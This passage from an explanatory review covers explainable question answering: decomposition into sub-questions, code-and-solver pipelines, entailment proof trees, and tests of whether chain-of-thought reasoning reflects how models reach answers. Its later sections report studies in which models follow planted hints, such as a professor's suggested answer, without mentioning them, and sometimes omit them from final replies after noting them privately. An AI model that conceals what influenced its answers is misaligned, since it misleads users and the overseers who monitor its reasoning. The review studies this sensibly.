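The steps also don't explain how the system chooses its final result. A model picks from the answers produced by different ways of splitting the question, and it can also pick the answer produced without splitting it. This model contributes a good deal to performance, since F1 fell from 70.6 to 63.6 when Min and colleagues had the system choose one way of splitting the question before it saw any answers.

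### A notation for the steps

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, wanted decompositions that would work for any source of information. Their dataset, Break, has 83,978 questions about texts, images and databases, each with its steps written out by a crowdworker who saw only the question. One asks for the daughter's name in a sitcom whose mother also played a Harry Potter character. The steps are roughly:

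1. Return the actor who played Professor Sprout in Harry Potter.
2. Return the sitcom in which #1 played a mother.
3. Return the daughter's name in #2.

Each step uses one of 13 operations, such as selecting, filtering, counting or comparing, and refers to earlier results by number. Crowdworkers writing the steps could use few words beyond those in the question. Experts judged 97.4 percent of 500 sampled decompositions correct. A neural network trained to write decompositions was correct 54 percent of the time.

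Wolfson and colleagues then used the steps to answer 2,765 HotpotQA questions for which the system had to search Wikipedia.

| Method | Steps written by | Answer F1 | Both needed paragraphs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original question only | – | 43.3 | 46.3% |
| Answer each step in turn | People | 44.6 | 59.2% |
| Answer each step in turn | Neural network | 37.7 | 52.5% |
| Search with the steps, then BERT on the original question | People | 52.4 | 59.2% |
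| Search with the steps, then BERT on the original question | Neural network | 49.3 | 52.5% |

The system that answers step by step was at a disadvantage because it had no procedure for some yes/no questions and its reader had not been trained on HotpotQA. Still, the most accurate method's steps explain the least. It uses them to find paragraphs, and then a black box reads the paragraphs and answers the original question. *Complex Reading Comprehension Through Question Decomposition* (2022) describes a similar system, in which the reader receives the sub-questions attached to the original question and never answers them one by one. The sub-questions may well help the reader, but they don't show how it reached its answer.

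### Steps written for existing readers

A decomposition is of little use if no available reader can answer its steps. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, therefore fitted the questions to the readers. Their system, ModularQA, has a reader trained on SQuAD and a calculator. A third part, the question generator, writes one question at a time and sends it to one of them. A DROP question asks how many years a country's services sector took to rebound:

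1. The generator asks the reader in what year the sector rebounded. Answer: 2003.
2. It asks the reader when the sector started to take a dip. Answer: 2002.
3. It asks the calculator for the difference. Answer: 1.

The original question never mentions a dip, so DecompRC could not have produced the second step by cutting.

The researchers produced the steps for training the generator automatically. For example, if a question's answer was 1, a program looked for pairs of numbers in the paragraph that differ by 1. Another model, trained on SQuAD, then wrote questions with those numbers as answers, and the researchers kept the questions that their reader model answered correctly.

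ModularQA scored 87.9 F1 on the roughly one-fifth of DROP that suits it, compared with 91.6 for a leading black box. It beat the black box on slightly altered versions of such questions, 63.3 to 56.2. On HotpotQA it scored 61.8, behind DecompRC at 70.3 and a black box at 75.5. Khot and colleagues suspect that the other two benefit from shortcuts in HotpotQA, which is likely because many of its questions need only one paragraph. But 65 percent of ModularQA's errors on HotpotQA came from steps with several answers or a yes/no answer, which its parts can't handle.

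The researchers call the questions and answers a faithful explanation. That is right for the services example, where the calculator received only 2003 and 2002. It is less clear for another example, where the task is to name the British actor born on 10 July 1977 who starred in *12 Years a Slave*. ModularQA's first question is who stars in the film, and the answer is Chiwetel Ejiofor. Its second is which British actor was born on that date, and the answer is again Ejiofor, which the system returns. The second question doesn't use the first answer, so the system might have returned Ejiofor even if the first answer had been somebody else.

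ModularQA also tries many series of questions and picks one by a score that comes partly from a neural network. When Khot and colleagues made it take the most likely question at each step instead, its F1 on DROP fell from 87.9 to 60.2. The user sees the chosen series but not how it was chosen.

Crowdworkers compared ModularQA's explanations with DecompRC's on 155 questions. They found ModularQA's easier to understand in 78 percent of cases and trusted its answer more in 67 percent. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. The researchers' own inspection of 40 questions gives a more useful figure. ModularQA answered 28 of them correctly, and it reached 93 percent of those correct answers through valid steps.

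### Language models that delegate

General language models can divide a question without special training. In *Decomposed Prompting* (2022), one prompt shows a model how to split a task into smaller ones, and each smaller task goes to a handler with its own prompt and examples. A handler can split its task again, and a developer can test or replace it without changing the others. The steps are tied more closely to the answer than when a model writes its reasoning and answer together, because each handler works on the task it receives. But a handler asked when Bill Watts was born may answer from parametric memory, and the list of steps would not show that it had.

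### From question to code, and from code to answer

In a stricter approach, the language model only translates the question into a formal language such as computer code. A solver, an ordinary program that always gives the same result for the same input, then works out the answer. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes one example, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Logic-LM* (2023) divides the work the same way for logic problems.

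Suppose a nurse asks for the dose for a nine-year-old with kidney disease, and the model turns the leaflet into this code:

```
age = 9
kidney_disease = True
dose = 400
if 6 <= age <= 12: dose = 200
if kidney_disease: dose = dose / 2
```

Running the code gives 100 mg. The answer is guaranteed to follow from the code, since anyone can run the five lines and get the same result. However, there is no guarantee that the code matches the leaflet. If the model left out the last line, the code would still run without an error and return 200. The model could also guess the dose and write "dose = 100", and the solver would return that guess.

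*Logic-LM* promises faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct, but that condition mixes faithfulness with correctness. Even when the translation is wrong, the code still produced the answer, so it is a faithful account of that stage. The main attraction of the method is that the error is in the code, where people can look for it. The nurse can compare the lines with the leaflet. The applicant whom the council refused could find the stray address among the facts in the code, and the council could correct that line and run the rest again. As with hard selection, she still couldn't tell why the model had picked out that address.

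Recent systems repair code that fails to run. *SymbolLKG* (2026) has a language model write code for solvers such as Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. If the solver reports an error, the model receives the message and revises the code. This catches broken code but not a missing exception for kidney disease, because the code still runs without it. The paper claims that the output is a rigorous proof, but it proves only that the conclusion follows from the code. Whether the conclusion follows from the original problem depends on how accurately the model translated that problem into code.

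How often the whole process succeeds depends on both the translation into code and the solver that runs it. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports results on puzzles about working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. With two houses and two features, such as a resident's job and pet, Python code written by GPT-4o solved every puzzle, and code by the much smaller CodeLlama 13B solved 97.5 percent. The figures fell to 87.5 and 7.5 percent with six houses and two features, and to 12.5 percent and zero with six houses and six features. The solver itself caused some failures. When GPT-4o wrote in Prolog, a logic programming language, every puzzle with six houses and three or more features failed because the solver ran out of memory.

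Both models are old, and newer ones may write much better code. Puzzles are also easier to translate than documents in one respect, because they state every condition that matters. A leaflet may give the exception for kidney disease two pages after the dose, or leave it to the prescriber. The pharmacist could test the translation of a leaflet by changing the children's dose to 150 mg, moving the exception to another page, and checking whether the code has the new dose and still includes the exception.

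## How do systems that build an answer from facts and proofs work?

Code can work out a dose from a drug leaflet because the leaflet states the doses. School science questions omit most of the facts needed to answer them, so a system has to find those facts and connect them. Researchers have built several systems that link facts into a chain, graph or tree that leads to the answer and that people can inspect.

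### Six facts for one science question

In WorldTree, a dataset of school science questions with explanations made of linked facts, a full explanation takes six facts on average. Thayaparan and colleagues name two kinds of linking fact. In the example about rubbing sticks, "a stick is a kind of object" would be a grounding fact, and "to rub together means to move against" would be lexical glue. The central facts state the scientific principle.

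Long chains are prone to semantic drift, the tendency to string facts together into a wrong conclusion. A system could combine "a stick is a kind of object", "a magnet is a kind of object" and "a magnet attracts iron" to conclude that sticks attract iron. All three facts are true, but "object" is too general a category to connect sticks with magnets. If each link in a six-link chain independently had a 90 percent chance of being sound, the whole chain would be sound only about 53 percent of the time.

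### TableILP and the best-connected graph

Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, tried to control drift with explicit rules. Their system, TableILP, answers multiple-choice science questions from tables of short phrases, such as a list of countries and their hemispheres. It works as follows:

1. It picks the seven tables whose words best match the question, and up to 20 rows from each.
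2. It treats the phrases in the question, the answer options, the table cells and the column headings as nodes in a graph.
3. It scores how similar pairs of nodes are, from 0 to 1, and drops weak matches.
4. It searches for the connected set of nodes with the highest total score that links the question to exactly one option. That option is the answer.

The search is an integer linear program, a standard way of finding the best combination of yes/no choices under fixed rules. Matches add to the total and each row subtracts a point, so including an extra fact helps only if its matches add more than that. Among other rules, a graph can use at most four rows from one table, and it can join two tables only through columns that people have marked as compatible.

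One exam question asks in which month New York State has its longest period of daylight. Suppose one table lists places and their hemispheres, and another lists the month of each hemisphere's longest day. Suppose the similarity measure also scores "northern" and "southern" at 0.7 because the words are related. These scores are invented, and the weights are simpler than the real ones.

| Part of the score | June | December |
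|---|---|---|
| "New York State" matches a cell in the first table | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Northern" matches the hemisphere in the second table, minus 0.1 for joining tables | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "Longest period of daylight" matches a column heading | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The option matches a cell in the second table | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two question phrases used, at 0.3 each | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two rows used, at −1 each | −2.0 | −2.0 |
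| Total | 2.1 | 1.8 |

June scores higher because the December graph depends on matching "northern" with "southern". If the question named New Zealand instead, the same arithmetic would correctly give December the higher score.

TableILP scored 61.5 percent on 129 unseen questions from New York's fourth-grade science exams. An earlier system that reasoned with logical rules scored 47.5 percent, and a search program given the same table rows rewritten as plain sentences scored 51.2 percent. But a method that only measures how strongly the words of the question and each option are associated on the web scored 60.7 percent, so these exams evidently allow shortcuts too. With so few questions, the gap between that method and TableILP is too small to show that TableILP is better.

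TableILP depended less on such shortcuts. Khashabi and colleagues replaced the wrong options in 108 development questions with words that often appear in web searches for the question, such as "history" and "eastern". The word-association method's score fell by 24.4 points, while TableILP's fell by 10.5. Before the change, TableILP scored 85.0 percent on these questions, far above its test score, probably because the researchers had designed many of the tables with these questions in mind. The tables are more likely to lack a fact needed for a new question.

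The experiment provides little evidence about semantic drift, because TableILP's graphs used only 2.3 rows on average, mostly from one table. A typical question is what sleet, rain, snow and hail are forms of, and four similar rows all support the answer "precipitation". Combining rows did improve the score, which fell to 51.0 when the researchers allowed only one row.

### A logic prover that accepts near matches

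*NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) builds on Prolog, a programming language that proves statements by working backwards. To prove that Socrates was born in Greece, a Prolog program might use the rule that a person born in a city was also born in that city's country. It then has to prove that he was born in Athens and that Athens is in Greece. An ordinary prover needs exact matches, so a rule about what "is located in" Greece would miss a sentence about what "lies in" Greece.

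NLProlog turns names and phrases into lists of numbers and compares those:

similarity(a, b) = ½ · (1 + cos(a, b))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A proof's score is either the product of its similarities or the lowest of them, and the system picks the candidate answer whose proof scores highest. For the Watts question, suppose "is the son of" matches one part of a rule at 0.9 and "born" matches the other at 0.8. The proof then scores 0.72 if the system uses the product and 0.8 if it uses the minimum.

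The prover ignores matches that score below 0.5, a lenient cut-off because unrelated lists score exactly 0.5. Whenever it finds a proof, it raises the cut-off to that proof's score, so it then looks only for better proofs. People supply the shape of the rules, such as "p(X, Z) if q(X, Y) and r(Y, Z)", and training adjusts the numbers that stand for p, q and r.

On 194 development questions about which country something belongs to, NLProlog scored 77.8 percent, and the best neural reader in the comparison scored 66.5. On MedHop, a dataset about drug interactions, NLProlog scored 65.8 percent on the development questions but only 29.3 on the hidden test, 18.5 points below the published score of a reader it had beaten on the development questions. Weber and colleagues could not find out why, because they had no access to the test questions.

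The proofs also show less of the reasoning than they seem to. Removing all the rules lowered the MedHop development score by only 1.5 points, while removing the trained adjustment to the numbers that represent drugs and proteins lowered it to 37.1. In one proof that a concert hall is in Russia, the system matched the hall with Saint Petersburg, as if they were the same thing. Weber and colleagues suspect that much of the reasoning happens in these matches. A reader can see the match in the proof, but has to guess what the system learned about halls and cities from its training data.

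The researchers examined 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong and a neural reader got right, and attributed 49 percent of the errors to matching the wrong names. Often the system had relied on a rough guess, such as choosing a record label from the artist's country.

### Trees for answers that somebody else supplied

In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) wanted explanations that also show how the facts combine. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, has 1,840 trees for science questions, averaging 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps each. Each step is an entailment, meaning that a person would typically infer the conclusion from the statements below it. Trained annotators built the trees mainly from WorldTree's facts, taking about 20 minutes per tree.

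The researchers trained language models to write such trees. One explained why cheese won't melt in the fridge roughly like this:

1. Things in a cold place stay cold, and a refrigerator cools things. So things in a refrigerator stay cold.
2. The cheese is in the refrigerator. So the cheese will stay cold.
3. Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures. So the cheese will not melt.

In the main tests, the models had to build trees from supplied facts.

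| Facts supplied | Trees that fully matched the annotators' |
|---|---|
| Only the necessary ones | 35.3% |
| The necessary ones among 30 | 25.6% |
| 25 that a search found in the whole collection | 2.9% |

The automatic comparison is too strict, because the same facts can form more than one valid tree. When Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees from the easiest task themselves, they judged 58 percent correct. The drop in the last row is partly due to the search program, which found only about two-thirds of the necessary facts.

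The model receives the correct answer along with the question, so even a perfect tree here only justifies that answer. In one example, the question is whether a person outside a dark room can see someone inside, and the answer is no. The model chose the right facts but concluded in one step that the person outside can see the person inside. It could contradict the answer this way because it didn't need the tree to find the answer.

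Researchers still use EntailmentBank, but not always for multi-step proofs. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025), a paper on translating sentences into formal logic, splits the dataset's proof trees into single steps. Results on single steps cannot show whether a system avoids semantic drift.

### Entailer and proofs from a model's own statements

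Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, used proofs to choose the answer. In their experiments, Entailer had no passage to read. A language model with 11 billion parameters wrote the facts, and the same model judged them. In its most accurate version, the system works as follows:

1. It turns each answer option into a statement, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity".
2. The model scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true.
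3. The model writes six sets of facts that might support the statement.
4. The model scores each fact, and also scores whether the statement follows from them. The system multiplies these scores and keeps the set with the highest product.
5. It tries to support each fact in the same way, up to three levels deep, and keeps the additions only where they raise the score.
6. It returns the option with the highest-scoring proof.

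Suppose the model gives the statement "A suit of armor conducts electricity" a score of only 0.60. It gives "A suit of armor is made of metal" 0.98, "Metals conduct electricity" 0.97 and the inference from these facts 0.95. The proof scores 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.90, so the system can rely on the two facts instead of the model's lower score for the statement itself. Multiplying the scores also helps prevent drift, because each doubtful step lowers the total.

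Entailer answered 75.2 percent of 500 questions correctly on OpenBookQA, a science dataset, the same as when the same model scored the options directly. On QuaRTz, another dataset, it scored 75.4 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for direct scoring. Building proofs therefore did not make this model less accurate, but it took about 360 seconds per question. Entailer was still less accurate than the strongest models of 2022. The researchers cite 91.0 percent on OpenBookQA for a model with 540 billion parameters that had seen worked examples.

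Six people from the researchers' own institute rated 100 of Entailer's proofs without knowing which system had produced them. They said the conclusion clearly followed in more than 70 percent, compared with 34 percent of the explanations from Macaw, an earlier system. They also judged about 90 percent of Entailer's facts correct. But all of these proofs had a single step and led to correct answers, so the ratings don't show how good the longer proofs are, or whether people could spot a bad proof.

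Tafjord and colleagues call the proofs faithful because the highest-scoring proof determines the answer. The final choice is faithful in this sense, but the scores still come from a black-box model. When the model scores how well facts support a conclusion, its input includes the conclusion, so it may score the inference highly just because it already rates the conclusion as true.

The researchers examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the model's direct answer was right. In 20 percent, one of the supporting "facts" nearly repeated the conclusion, so the proof added little to a direct guess. In a third, the model relied on a false statement, such as that plants grow closer together when water is scarce. In 8 percent, both the facts and the reasoning looked fine, but the case was an exception. For example, seeds are often inside fruits, and a strawberry is a fruit, but its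 seeds are on the outside.

A person can correct a false fact in a proof. In a hypothetical exchange, Entailer answers that a magnet attracts a penny because copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper isn't magnetic, and the system adds this to the model's input and tries again. Tafjord and colleagues did not test such corrections in their Entailer experiments, but they report that a related system, TeachMe, already used them.

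### Choosing facts, then drawing one conclusion

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, returned to questions that come with a text. Their system repeats two steps:

1. Selection: a language model reads the question and all the available facts, and picks a few.
2. Inference: the model reads only the facts it picked, without the question, and writes one conclusion. The system adds this conclusion to the available facts.

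The system runs for a fixed number of rounds and gives its last conclusion as the answer. For the Watts question, the selection step should pick the two Watts sentences, and the inference step should derive from them that Erik Watts's father was born on May 5, 1939.

In the selection step, the model scores existing sentences instead of writing new ones, because Creswell and colleagues found that the model often made up facts when it could write freely. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) builds on the same design and keeps this restriction. Hiding the question from the inference step is stricter than ordinary hard selection, where the answering part can still use the question's wording as a shortcut.

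In one example, the question is what colour Greg is, and the only facts given are that Greg is a lion and Brian is a white lion. The system first infers that lions are often white, then that Greg is white. A reader can see that the general claim rests on a single lion and decide whether that is enough evidence.

On ten sets of reasoning problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.8 percent with this method, 41.3 percent when it wrote out all its reasoning at once, and 2.9 percent when it answered directly. The 2.9 percent is misleading because a direct answer had to match the correct wording exactly. When the same model only had to choose among options, it scored 57.3 percent, though guessing also raises that score.

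Creswell and colleagues scored proofs by their overlap with reference proofs, dividing the number of steps the two proofs share by the number of distinct steps in the two proofs together, as ERASER does with words. After further training, Selection-Inference scored higher on this measure than the same model trained to write the whole proof at once. The score measures agreement with a reference proof and does not require a person to judge whether the proof is convincing.

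The method assumes that the text contains everything needed, and the problems consist of short, artificial sentences such as "Julius is a swan". Selecting facts from real documents would be much harder. The selection step could also choose an answer first and then pick facts that lead to it, as with hard selection.

### A Bayesian network between the model and the decision

Leonelli's proposal, Glassbox, leaves the reasoning to a Bayesian network and is meant for decisions with fixed criteria. Experts build the network in advance, linking factors such as residence, income and employment to eligibility for a benefit. If the language model's reports on these factors conflict, the network prompts the model to recheck the relevant documents.

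The network should treat these reports as uncertain evidence, so that a misreading doesn't determine the answer on its own. For the applicant whose file contains somebody else's address, suppose the rest of the file gives a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, that she has lived in the district for two years. The language model then reports that she hasn't. If such a report is four times as likely for people who fail the rule as for people who meet it, the odds fall to 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69. Treating the report as fact would have reduced the probability to zero.

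This protects her from one error, but the same calculation would weaken a correct report about someone in unusual circumstances, because the report would be classed as a probable mistake.

Glassbox is a position paper from 2026, and Leonelli says that nobody has built the system. The only demonstration is an invented benefit application. The model's output lists the applicant as unemployed but includes unclear signs of regular income. The network detects the conflict, and rechecking the income evidence resolves it. The final probability of eligibility, 0.87, is an illustration, not a test result. Leonelli also says that getting a figure like "four times as likely" from a language model is an unsolved problem.

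Leonelli also warns that a badly designed network would produce consistent, detailed and wrong records of its reasoning. Officials might trust these records more than a language model's unexplained answer because the records look auditable.

### What a person checking a proof still has to trust

Like a single supporting sentence, a proof can leave out the exception for kidney disease, and the nurse could then check every line without finding the error. These proofs rest on what a person would typically infer, so one more fact can overturn their conclusions, whereas a valid mathematical proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs lack the guarantees of formal ones.

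The nurse also has to trust the facts themselves. If they come from the leaflet, she can look them up there. If the model wrote them from parametric memory, as in Entailer, she has to check them in another source, and it is easy to skip that when a fact sounds right.

The system may also have misread her question. Entailer uses a separate model to turn the question and each option into a statement. If that model dropped the words "with kidney disease", the system could give a flawless proof of the wrong statement. TableILP had a similar problem with a question about changing water from a liquid to a solid. A row about cooling and a row about heating both contain "liquid" and "solid", so the two options would have tied. Khashabi and colleagues had to add patterns such as "from X to Y" to tell them apart, and without this kind of matching the test score fell from 61.5 to 55.6 percent.

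Systems that compare whole proofs partly address the problem of missing facts. TableILP and Entailer look for support for every option, so a designer could show the nurse the best proof for 100 mg next to the one for 200 mg. She would then see the exception for kidney disease, if the system had considered 100 mg.

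## Does a language model's written reasoning explain its answer?

A general language model usually responds to a question with a few paragraphs of prose in which it appears to work out its answer, rather than with a proof or a program. Researchers call this prose a free-text explanation. The explanation can have caused the answer only if the model wrote the explanation first.

### Explaining after the answer and before it

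In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built both kinds of system. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" contradicts "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" because people hold sticks in their hands.

The first system chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Its accuracy was 84.0 percent, the same as a similar system that wrote no explanations. The researchers read its explanations for 80 correctly labelled examples and judged only about 35 percent of the explanations correct.

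The second system had two separate networks. One wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and the other chose a label after reading only that explanation. Label accuracy fell to 81.6 percent, but 49.8 percent of the explanations were correct, and a version with attention raised that to 64.3 percent. Some of the gain over the first system probably came from tuning, because the researchers tuned the first system for accurate labels and the second for good explanations.

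Camburu and colleagues concluded that people could trust the second system's reasons more. Its design resembles hard selection and has a similar weakness. The labelling network predicted the right label 96.8 percent of the time from human-written explanations alone, so the first network could choose a label and then write the kind of explanation that goes with it.

In chain of thought, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model also writes its reasoning before its answer. A typical prompt adds "Let's think step by step". However, the model still has access to the question and any passage when it answers. It could write that Erik Watts's father is Bill Watts and still take the birth date from the sentence that matches the surname.

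### Cutting the reasoning short

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to damage the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they kept none of it, then only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, asking the model for its answer each time.

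They plotted how often the answer matched the one the model gave after its full reasoning. The score is the area above that curve, so 0 means cutting the reasoning never changed the answer, and a higher score means the model relied on it more. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The table shows the scores for five of the eight sets.

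| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing out the reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on the school science questions, compared with more than 60 percent on algebra. This is probably because the model could already answer the science questions without it. If so, a nurse who asks an easy question may get reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

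Lanham and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful even if the model reached its answer before writing the explanation. Similarly, a doctor who recognises a rash at a glance can still truthfully say which spots she noticed. When researchers plant a mistake in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, a model that depends on its reasoning can also appear to ignore it. If the model corrects the mistake two sentences later, its answer stays the same because it used its reasoning.

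Two further tests checked whether the reasoning text helped the model in ways a reader could not see. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of similar length gave no better accuracy than answering without reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, which suggests that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words. But larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, and the models in use today are far more capable than those of 2023.

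Breaking the question into sub-questions seems to make the model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting the answers to sub-questions changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines such corruption with measurements of the model's internal states to find where in the reasoning a step has the most influence.

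### Planting a hint

Damaging the reasoning can show that it influenced the answer, but not that it left out something else that did. The hint test looks for omissions. Suppose a tester uses the invented drug leaflet, which gives adults 400 mg and children 200 mg:

1. She asks for a nine-year-old's dose, with the options 100, 200, 400 and 800 mg. The model chooses 200 mg.
2. She asks again, but adds: "A Stanford professor believes the answer is 400 mg."
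3. If the model now chooses 400 mg, she keeps the case. Otherwise, she discards it.
4. She checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. If the model wrote only that a nine-year-old is nearly adult size and can take the adult dose, the case would not count as faithful. A nurse reading this reasoning would argue about the child's size, although the professor's hint had changed the answer.

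The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added features to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by an expert, and found that these influenced the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The models they tested are now old.

In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The study used six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

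Young extended this to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 300 exam questions from MMLU and 198 graduate-level science questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Text hints led models to that answer in 10,276 cases, which Young also used to compare judges. By the main judge's count, the faithfulness rate was 69.7 percent overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had little to do with its rate.

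The main judge of whether the reasoning depended on the hint was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Young also used a second procedure, which first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint. Three other language models then voted on the cases without a match.

| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and vote |
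|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gave it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about hints that apply social pressure, such as the professor's opinion, but this is true only by the first judge's count. By the second judge's count, models acknowledged the professor more often than any other source. Many of them probably mentioned the professor and then gave other grounds for the answer. Such a mention would at least warn a nurse, but the model would mislead her if it then said it had relied on the leaflet alone.

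Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 percent, is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier 39 percent. To explain the gap, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will acknowledge other hints.

The replies users see may reveal less than the models' private reasoning. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but in only 28.6 percent of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young calls this suppression, though a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a nurse who sees only a reply that omits the hint would not learn about it.

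### Asking the model to report hints

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether telling models to disclose such influences makes them do so, using 11 models and exam questions with misleading hints. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials. This figure is not comparable with Young's, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had less reason to mention it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate to only 21.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

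Explicitly instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 percent. But accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the rate at which the models followed misleading hints rose by 23.7 points. They also reported a hint in 68.2 percent of the 220 trials that had none.

The scoring may explain some of these results. A program counted a response as mentioning the hint if it contained words such as "hint", "notice" or "observe". A model that wrote "I notice no hints" would have counted as reporting one, which makes the 100 percent less impressive. If Mehta scored the trials without hints in the same way, many of the responses counted as false reports may not have reported a hint at all.

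When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4 percent of the time. He takes this as evidence that they had noticed the hints and chosen not to mention them. But each model could reread the question before replying, and finding a hint on rereading doesn't show that the hint affected the first answer.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so people should not rely on that reasoning alone. They accept that it is useful for communication and for monitoring a model, but they call for methods that check it against what happens inside the model.

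Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that much of the evidence comes from the hint test, which counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on so many calculations that any short account has to leave most of them out. Reasoning that doesn't mention the professor can still describe other things that contributed to the answer.

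They repeated the hint test on three small models and three sets of questions, and at least 80 percent of the cases failed. They then ran other tests on the failed cases. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of these cases, and the highest figure was 60 percent. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it even though it never mentioned the hint.

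They also let the models try again. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more attempts as a sign of incompleteness. This is weak evidence, because the chance would rise for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. A model that did so in 13 percent of independent attempts would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent, over 16 attempts, but the nurse usually gets only one.

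Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

In an invented example, a model gives "400 mg" a probability of 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. Adding the professor to the question but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning about the child's size raises it from 0.10 to 0.55, an indirect effect of 0.45. Most of the professor's influence on the answer therefore comes through reasoning that never mentions him.

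For the professor hint, the researchers found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer, rather than only justifying one that was already settled. But although the argument about the child's size influenced the answer, the nurse cannot tell from it that the model made this argument because of the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, and they are right. They also admit that the language model they used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. They repeated two of the tests on cases that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

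In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt both the explanations and the tests. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter the answer. If an answer changes when a hint is added, the hint may therefore not be the cause, in which case the explanation need not mention it. Testers can reduce this problem by asking each question several times with and without the hint.

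They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. A model could set out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This use is sensible but hard to reconcile with their statement that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A doctor who checks the evidence herself can act on a good argument regardless of how the model produced it, but she needs a faithful explanation to predict how the model will assess the next patient.

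### Predicting the model's next answer

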